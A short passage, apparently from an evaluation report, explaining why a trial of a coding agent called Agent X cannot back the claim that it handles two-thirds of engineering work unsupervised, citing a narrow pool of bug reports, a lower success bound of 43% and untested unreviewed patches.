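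This report could not support the claim "Agent X can do two-thirds of our engineering work without supervision." The pool contained only bug reports for one system, and even on those the true success rate could be as low as 43%. The trial also did not test what would happen if nobody reviewed the patches.
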